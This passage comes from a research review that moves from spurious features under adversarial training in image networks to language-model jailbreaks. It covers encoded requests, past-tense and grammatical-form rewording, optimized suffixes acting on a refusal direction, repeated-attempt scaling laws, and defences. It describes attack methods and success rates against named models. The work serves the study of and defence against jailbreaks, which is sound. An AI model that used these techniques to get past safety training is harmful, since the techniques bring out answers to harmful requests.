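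The same thing happened when the cue was brightness, with some pictures made 25% brighter and others 25% darker. To test real backgrounds, the researchers continued training their networks on ImageNet-9 pictures with either matching or random backgrounds, then attacked each network on the kind of picture it had trained on. Matching backgrounds raised accuracy both with and without an attack, and the gain was larger under attack in nearly all cases.

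These networks were more accurate under attack because they relied on a feature that would cause errors in a new environment. This contradicts a simple version of the feature account, in which attackers can exploit every spurious feature. If attackers can exploit only the features that are easy to reverse, adversarial training should reduce reliance on faint spurious features, such as the grain of one hospital's scanner, and increase reliance on bold ones, such as a lake in the background. Moayeri and colleagues tested mostly bold features.

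### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, by Yipei Wang, Zhaoying Pan and Xiaoqian Wang, studies a case that Moayeri and colleagues' theory leaves out, in which ordinary training already produces some reliance on the spurious feature. The label is +1 or −1. The core feature always follows the label, but with noise that makes it an imperfect predictor. The spurious feature is also noisy and agrees with the label in a share ζ of the training data. Because the core feature is imperfect, even the best linear classifier for the training data gives the spurious one some weight. The paper measures distribution robustness as accuracy on a balanced test set, where the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

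Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the classifier does. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a two-stage process. They fit a classifier to clean data, use it to perturb every training example once, and then fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. Comparing the two classifiers shows the effect of the perturbations.

A small example shows how the result depends on the norm. Suppose each feature has standard deviation 1 and is centred on +1 or −1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label 70% of the time. The ℓ∞ perturbation moves each feature by 0.2 against the label. The ℓ2 perturbation has the same overall length but points along the first classifier's weights. The last three columns give accuracy in percent on unperturbed data.

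| Classifier | Weight on the spurious feature (core = 1) | Spurious feature agrees with the label | Spurious feature disagrees | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to clean data | 0.21 | 88.3 | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| Fitted to ℓ∞-perturbed data | 0.14 | 87.0 | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| Fitted to ℓ2-perturbed data | 0.26 | 88.9 | 76.3 | 82.6 |

The ℓ∞ perturbation lowers both features' average agreement with the label by 0.2. The core feature's average falls from 1 to 0.8, a loss of a fifth. The spurious feature is wrong 30% of the time, so its average starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2, a loss of half. A classifier trained against this perturbation therefore relies less on the spurious feature. The ℓ2 perturbation concentrates on the feature with the larger weight, so it mostly weakens the core feature and makes the spurious one relatively more useful.

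The benefit shrinks as the bias gets stronger. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, the same ℓ∞ perturbation reduces the usefulness of the spurious and core features by about the same proportion, and the spurious feature's relative weight barely changes (from 0.76 to 0.78). If the core feature also separates the classes more clearly, with its two centres at +2 and −2, the weight on the spurious feature falls again, from 0.35 to 0.31.

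Wang, Pan and Wang report this pattern. ℓ∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on balanced data when the bias is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. When the bias is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate, perturbations under both norms can reduce accuracy. The effect may not be large, since their theoretical comparison used a budget of only 0.01, and in the example above a budget twenty times larger raised balanced test accuracy by only 0.6 points.

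They checked the two-stage shortcut against standard adversarial training, which generates new perturbations at every step, and found the same pattern. But they used only simulated data with two features, and a linear classifier. They explain that in real data the strength of a spurious correlation is fairly easy to control, but the separability of each feature would be difficult to measure or adjust. Without measuring separability, nobody can check whether it explains why ℓ∞ training increased the background gap in some of Moayeri and colleagues' networks but not in others.

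When Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests on WideResNet-50s, ℓ∞ training sometimes seemed to make the network depend less on backgrounds than ordinary training did. They note that their theory can't explain this. Lower ordinary accuracy might contribute to the smaller gaps, since a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. Wang, Pan and Wang's analysis is another possible explanation.

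### Other designs and other ways of training

Moayeri and colleagues report that all their findings also held for five more pairs of convolutional networks (ShuffleNet, MobileNet, VGG, DenseNet and ResNeXt), with one network in each pair adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The largest background gap among the adversarially trained WideResNets was 50% larger than the ordinary network's.

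The evidence for vision transformers is incomplete. Gavrikov and colleagues' XCiT results cover shape and texture, but their images don't separate objects from the backgrounds they usually appear with. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, found that transformers with enough pre-training data resist spurious correlations better than convolutional networks, mainly because they learn more from the examples in which the correlation fails. They compared architectures but did not compare ordinary with adversarial training. Testing adversarially trained transformers on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds would fill this gap, and such a study may already exist.

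*Corner Cases* cites a study that ranked ImageNet pictures by their spurious cues and found that a network's reliance on such cues depends more on its training data than on how it was trained. If that is right, adversarial training on a biased dataset mostly changes which of the dataset's cues a network uses.

Lu and colleagues trained networks without adversarial attacks, using images altered to imitate how human sight develops from birth to the age of 25. The images start out blurred, with little contrast or colour, and become clearer as training goes on. In the test with shapes hidden in scenes, a ResNet-50 trained this way named the shape 36% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary one. It named the scene 20% of the time, compared with about 60% for most other networks. Lu and colleagues also report that their networks resist adversarial attacks and image corruptions better than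 ordinary ones.

A shared cause would produce this kind of result, since one change to training reduced both reliance on the scene and vulnerability to attack. But the change may also have had two separate effects. Blurred, low-contrast pictures lack the fine detail that many attacks use, so training on them could make a network harder to attack whether or not it stopped using the scene. Lu and colleagues found that contrast changes did more than blur to make their networks rely on shape, with a shape bias of 0.73 for contrast alone, 0.41 for blur alone and 0.34 for the ordinary network. If the contrast-only networks also gained the most resistance to attack, the case for a shared cause would be stronger. If blur alone gave most of the resistance while the network kept naming the scene, the two improvements would have separate causes.

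## Whether language-model jailbreaks are distribution shift or worst-case search

Language-model jailbreaks resemble both adversarial examples and distribution shift failures in image classifiers. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge and varied collection of text. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what this safety training taught it to refuse.

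Researchers explain jailbreaks either as distribution shift or as worst-case search. In the first explanation, safety training covered fewer kinds of input than the model can understand, so the model answers a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Liu and colleagues take this view, noting that language models still produce inappropriate content under distribution shift. In the second, an optimizer searches for an input that stops the model from refusing, much as PGD searches for a perturbation, and finds one that no ordinary user would write.

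### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Safety training usually relies on human preferences. *SG-Bench* (2024) describes a process in which annotators compare possible responses and training then makes the preferred ones more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred response is normally a refusal. Some developers also train the model on adversarial prompts paired with safe answers. The paper argues that such data cannot cover every type of prompt the model will receive.

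Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two faults in safety training. One is mismatched generalization, in which the model has abilities from pretraining that safety training didn't cover. For example, GPT-4 could read requests in an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. Its safety training probably included few or no such requests, and it answered about a third of the harmful requests encoded this way.

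The other fault is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In one test of only 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 answered seven (22%) when given an instruction that made a refusal look out of place, two (6%) when given a neutral version of the instruction, and one (3%) when given the request alone.

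Mismatched generalization is an unusual kind of distribution shift. An encoded request is unfamiliar relative to safety training but familiar relative to pretraining, so the model understands it and fails only to refuse. Fog, by contrast, makes an image classifier worse at its whole task. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish jailbreaks, which bring out an ability the model has, from standard adversarial examples, which make a model err.

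A more capable model can therefore be easier to jailbreak. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not understand them.

Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives don't fit neatly under either distribution shift or worst-case search, because the objectives can conflict in plainly worded prompts that people can write without an optimizer. Wei and colleagues attribute the conflict to the training objective itself, so they don't expect more data or a larger model to remove the problem. However, they had no access to the commercial models' training data and could confirm their explanations only indirectly.

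### Refusal on reworded requests

If jailbreaks are a form of distribution shift, a simple change of wording should sometimes get past a refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the original requests, 57% after a single rewording, and 88% with up to 20 rewordings per request.

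Under a stricter automatic judge, the 88% success rate fell to 65%. The same judge found that strings other researchers had optimized against a different model worked on only 1% of requests. GPT-4o therefore resisted strings found by search but not an ordinary-looking question. This comparison somewhat understates how well search can work, because nobody had optimized those strings against GPT-4o.

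Researchers can study open models more closely because they can inspect the training data and internal activations. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2026) tested 16 models from eight families on 100 harmful requests written in eight grammatical forms, including commands, questions and passive sentences. It counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked. The success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher with the form each model was most vulnerable to than with commands. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the gap grew with size.

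The models' activations still carried information about which requests were harmful, even when refusals fell. Klerings and colleagues built a simple classifier on those activations, using only requests phrased as commands. It separated harmful requests from harmless lookalikes with a modest accuracy of about 70%, and it did about as well on the other seven forms.

One small model, Gemma-2 2B, has an internal feature that responds to commands. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse every harmful request phrased in other grammatical forms that it had previously answered. Strengthening random features had this effect only 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two thirds of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones and that it had previously answered. Weakening the feature in harmful commands produced a harmful answer only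 8% of the time. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both harm and grammatical form.

In the feature account, the command form is a spurious feature. Klerings and colleagues found that commands heavily outnumbered other forms in three open training datasets. Training on more varied sentences cut the worst-case jailbreak success rate from 85% to 8% without lowering general ability. This is the best evidence for the distribution-shift reading, because removing the proposed cause eliminated most of the failure.

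*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests why refusals might attach to surface features so easily. It compares training a model to give a fixed refusal with training it to give a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned either sentence within about 100 steps and repeated it almost perfectly on unseen harmful prompts. This did not happen with answers that had to fit the particular prompt. When one stock sentence is enough to fit the training data, training puts little pressure on the model to learn what makes a request harmful.

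### Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones

Some fixes for jailbreaks have been narrow. There is evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests they tested, at least one of their other attacks worked.

R2D2, a model adversarially trained against optimized strings, is the closest counterpart to an adversarially trained image network tested on new photographs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it answered 23% of plain harmful requests and 98% after they were reworded. Training against optimized strings had not protected it from a simple distribution shift, although its refusals were fairly weak to begin with.

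They also tried the opposite repair on GPT-3.5 Turbo, training it to refuse reworded requests. When these made up 5% of the extra training data, the success rate of past-tense attacks with new requests fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%. They did not test other kinds of attack.

Newer defences seem to generalise better. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text. The table shows its results, in percent, when its training included different kinds of harmful example.

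| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected, on average | Harmless requests answered | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests only | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| Optimized strings only | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| All three | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

The version trained on no jailbreaks did about as well as the version trained on every kind. One plausible explanation is that the model still represents a jailbroken request as harmful, as Klerings and colleagues found for reworded requests, so the defence only has to link that representation to a refusal. The developers ran these tests themselves, and an average can hide a type of attack that still works.

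*SecureCAI* (2026) reports a similar result for assistants that help security analysts. Attacks from categories missing from its training succeeded 7.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% for a standard method that trains a model on written principles. The paper attributes the difference to its own principles, which describe what is unsafe instead of listing attacks. The domain is narrow, so the result may not carry over to general assistants.

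Another approach needs no examples of attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the distribution-shift view directly by treating jailbreaks as anomalies. Its detector tries to reconstruct a model's internal representation of an input and flags the input if the reconstruction is poor. It performed consistently across attack types, whereas a competing detector adapted with labeled toxic conversations did much worse on some unseen ones. The detector may wrongly flag harmless input that is unusual. One harmless test set had slightly higher reconstruction errors, though they were still far below those of the attacks.

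Vulnerability to jailbreaks also appears to be partly a general trait of a model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared the answers of 82 models to the same questions and used the similarities to predict how often each model could be jailbroken. Answers to harmless questions predicted this about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful ones. Defences also transferred better between models with similar answers than between models from the same company, although the advantage was only about 4%. This is compatible with a shared cause, but it could also mean that some developers do more safety training of every kind.

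### What optimized strings act on

The jailbreak strings that an optimizer produces usually look like nonsense, but many of them also work on other requests and other models. This suggests that those strings don't exploit an accident of one model, as adversarial bugs in image networks do.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, optimized 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on four models. They then tried the strings on requests for which nobody had optimized them. To explain the results, they used the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones:

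v = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

Adding v to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ is the activation after an attacker adds a string, the string's push away from refusal is

push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

where ⟨a, v⟩ measures how far a points along v.

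Strings with a larger push transferred better, and requests that started less far along v were easier to jailbreak. Changes in other directions mattered less, and how much they mattered depended on the model. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in success. Transfer was far from universal. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, and strings transferred better from a harder-to-jailbreak model to an easier one than the reverse.

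These results fit Ilyas and colleagues' idea that attacks transfer because models share features, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) makes that claim for jailbreaks in its title. But the refusal direction is part of the mechanism that determines whether the model answers, not a pattern in the input. Two models could share it because their developers trained them to refuse similar requests.

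A result in *AnchorRep* (2026) resembles the distinction between shared features and bugs. Strings that the optimizer had fitted less closely to their original request worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for closely fitted strings. The paper hypothesizes that heavy optimization overfits to the original request, while light optimization finds a broader weakness.

Rewording weakens a feature that feeds the refusal direction, and optimized strings push activations away from the same direction. This could mean that a refusal mechanism that is too simple causes both kinds of jailbreak. It could equally mean that separate faults upstream disable the same mechanism.

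### A small failure rate and many attempts

The noise account of adversarial examples uses an error rate to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For language models, a failure rate instead gives an estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs. The model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can get different answers, and an attacker can keep trying with or without small random changes to the text. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, nearly one in five prompts got both the lowest and the highest possible harm score within ten answers.

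If a request has probability p of getting a harmful answer on each independent try, the chance that it gets none in k tries is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. If every request had p = 1%, about 37% of them would have gotten no harmful answer after 100 tries, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 after 1,000.

Real models mostly fail more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed attacks that used 159 harmful prompts on several commercial models and one open model. For each prompt, the chance that a model resisted all k attempts fell exponentially with k, as expected. For most models, however, the average of this chance over all prompts fell as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b.

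This happens because p, the failure rate per try, varies between requests. After k tries, the model has failed on most requests with p well above 1/k, and the remaining requests mainly have p below about 1/k. The average therefore depends on how many requests have a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law in k with exponent b when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

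A Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1, makes this concrete. With parameters 0.5 and 1, its density is 0.5/√p, and the share of requests with a failure rate below x is √x. A tenth of requests then have a failure rate below 1%. The share that never fail in k tries is

average of (1 − p)^k ≈ (√π/2) / √k ≈ 0.886/√k

At k = 100, about 8.9% of requests survive, close to the 10% whose failure rate is below 1/100. If every request instead had the average failure rate of one third, practically none would survive 100 tries. For a general Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the share that survives k tries falls roughly as k^(−α) for large k.

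Most of the failure rates in the data were much lower than this, often with a maximum of around 1% or 10%. The next table uses the same distribution, scaled down so that no rate exceeds 1% and the average is 0.33%. It shows the percentage of requests that have failed at least once.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a rate of 0.33% | Rates vary between 0 and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
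| 100 | 28 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 91 |

Even when a model's failure rate looks negligible in a single test, an attacker who keeps trying can therefore make it fail on nearly every request, though a minority of requests take many more attempts. The open model, Llama 3 8B, had no such minority, because every prompt succeeded within the number of attempts allowed. Its average attack success rate also rose faster than a power law.

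Search can also remove the resistant minority of requests. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that without optimized strings, attack success grew slowly with repeated attempts, following a power law. With optimized strings, it grew exponentially in weaker models but still followed a power law in stronger ones. In Llama-3.2-3B under attack, even the safest requests got a safe answer only about 90% of the time, so 100 tries would all get safe answers about 3 times in 100,000. Researchers disagree about whether the power law is ever exact. Feng and colleagues (2026) derive an exact one from Beta-distributed rates, whereas Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, finds that the exponent drifts as attempts increase. Biroli also suspects that reported switches to exponential growth reflect limited sets of test prompts.

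*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) connects a small failure rate to search more directly. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one with a small weight. Each prompt sentence that is more typical of the bad component increases that component's weight. The paper proves that if the two components are distinguishable enough, then for any behaviour with a nonzero probability, some prompt can bring it out, and the behaviour becomes more likely as the prompt gets longer.

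Suppose the bad component's weight w is 1 in 1,000 and each sentence is e (about 2.7) times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After n sentences, the odds of the bad component are about 0.001 × eⁿ, which passes even odds at seven sentences and 99% probability at twelve. If the bad component were ten times rarer, this attacker would need only two or three more sentences, but an attacker who relies on repeated tries would need ten times as many tries. If the assumptions hold, lowering a failure rate is a much better defence against repetition than against search.

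The theorem shows that such a prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find, and nobody knows how well a two-part mixture describes a real model. Like the theorems about image errors, this theorem is a rigorous result about a simplified case.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put small failure rates to practical use by estimating failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test, as Webb and colleagues did for classifiers. They compute the probability that each test query produces a particular harmful behaviour, even when it is far too small to observe by sampling. They then extrapolate from how the largest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry. But the extrapolation assumes that later queries resemble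 the test queries, so a new kind of attack could invalidate it.

### Where the comparison with images fails

PGD relies on changing colour values by tiny amounts. Text consists of separate tokens, so replacing one is always a jump, which may preserve the meaning or reverse it. Text has no obvious equivalent of the measurable distance between an input and the decision boundary in the half-space formula. It also has no standard equivalent of random noise, because a researcher must decide which variations of a sentence count as random.

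Researchers also have no agreed perturbation budget for text. Rewording a request may change most of its words while keeping roughly the same meaning, whereas an optimized string adds nonsense to the request without changing its words. A limit on the number of changed words could allow a short added string and forbid the rewording, while a rule that a person must find the text natural would do the reverse. Without a budget, the worst-case-shift account has no defined set of inputs to search for the worst case.

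People also often disagree about the correct response to a jailbreak prompt, whereas everyone agrees that a slightly altered panda is still a panda. A question about how people did something harmful in the past may be a disguised request or a real question about history, and a general answer may be of little use to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often gave such "dual-use" answers. Using three different judges, they measured success rates of 65%, 73% and 88% for the past-tense attack on GPT-4o.

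A model that refused everything would be immune to jailbreaks, so a low jailbreak success rate is weak evidence of robustness without the refusal rate on harmless requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can make models refuse harmless prompts that contain risky-sounding words. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, raising the share of refusal examples to 30% kept the attack success rate at zero but made the model refuse 61% of harmless borderline requests.

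### What each reading implies for defence

If jailbreaks are a form of distribution shift, developers should widen safety training until it covers what the model can understand. They could include more languages, grammatical forms and encodings, or teach principles that apply whatever the form. Wei and colleagues call the goal "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a simple filter cannot stop a request written in an encoding it cannot read.

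If jailbreaks are a worst-case search, covering more kinds of ordinary input is not enough, because the optimizer will look for whatever remains uncovered. Developers would need to train against strong searches and test each defence with attacks designed for it. They could also limit how many attempts each user gets and check the model's answers before releasing them. Limiting attempts also helps against repeated sampling, because when failure rates are low, halving the rate for every request only doubles the number of tries an attacker needs. If the model's objectives compete, neither broader coverage nor defences against search would fully fix the problem.

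An experiment could show how far jailbreaks that rely on distribution shift and those found by worst-case search share a cause. Researchers would train one copy of a model on widely varied harmful requests, as Klerings and colleagues did, and another copy against optimized strings. With both copies set to refuse harmless requests at the same rate, they would test each on kinds of rewording that neither had seen and against a new search aimed at that copy. If the varied training also made the search much less successful, and the training against optimized strings also stopped the reworded requests from working, the two kinds of jailbreak would largely share a cause.

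The success of *AttentionSwitch* with plain requests alone suggests that the first half of that prediction might hold, but R2D2's result suggests that the second half may fail. Measuring each copy's refusal direction would help explain a mixed result. If varied training closed the gaps in coverage but left that direction just as easy to push against, the search would still work.
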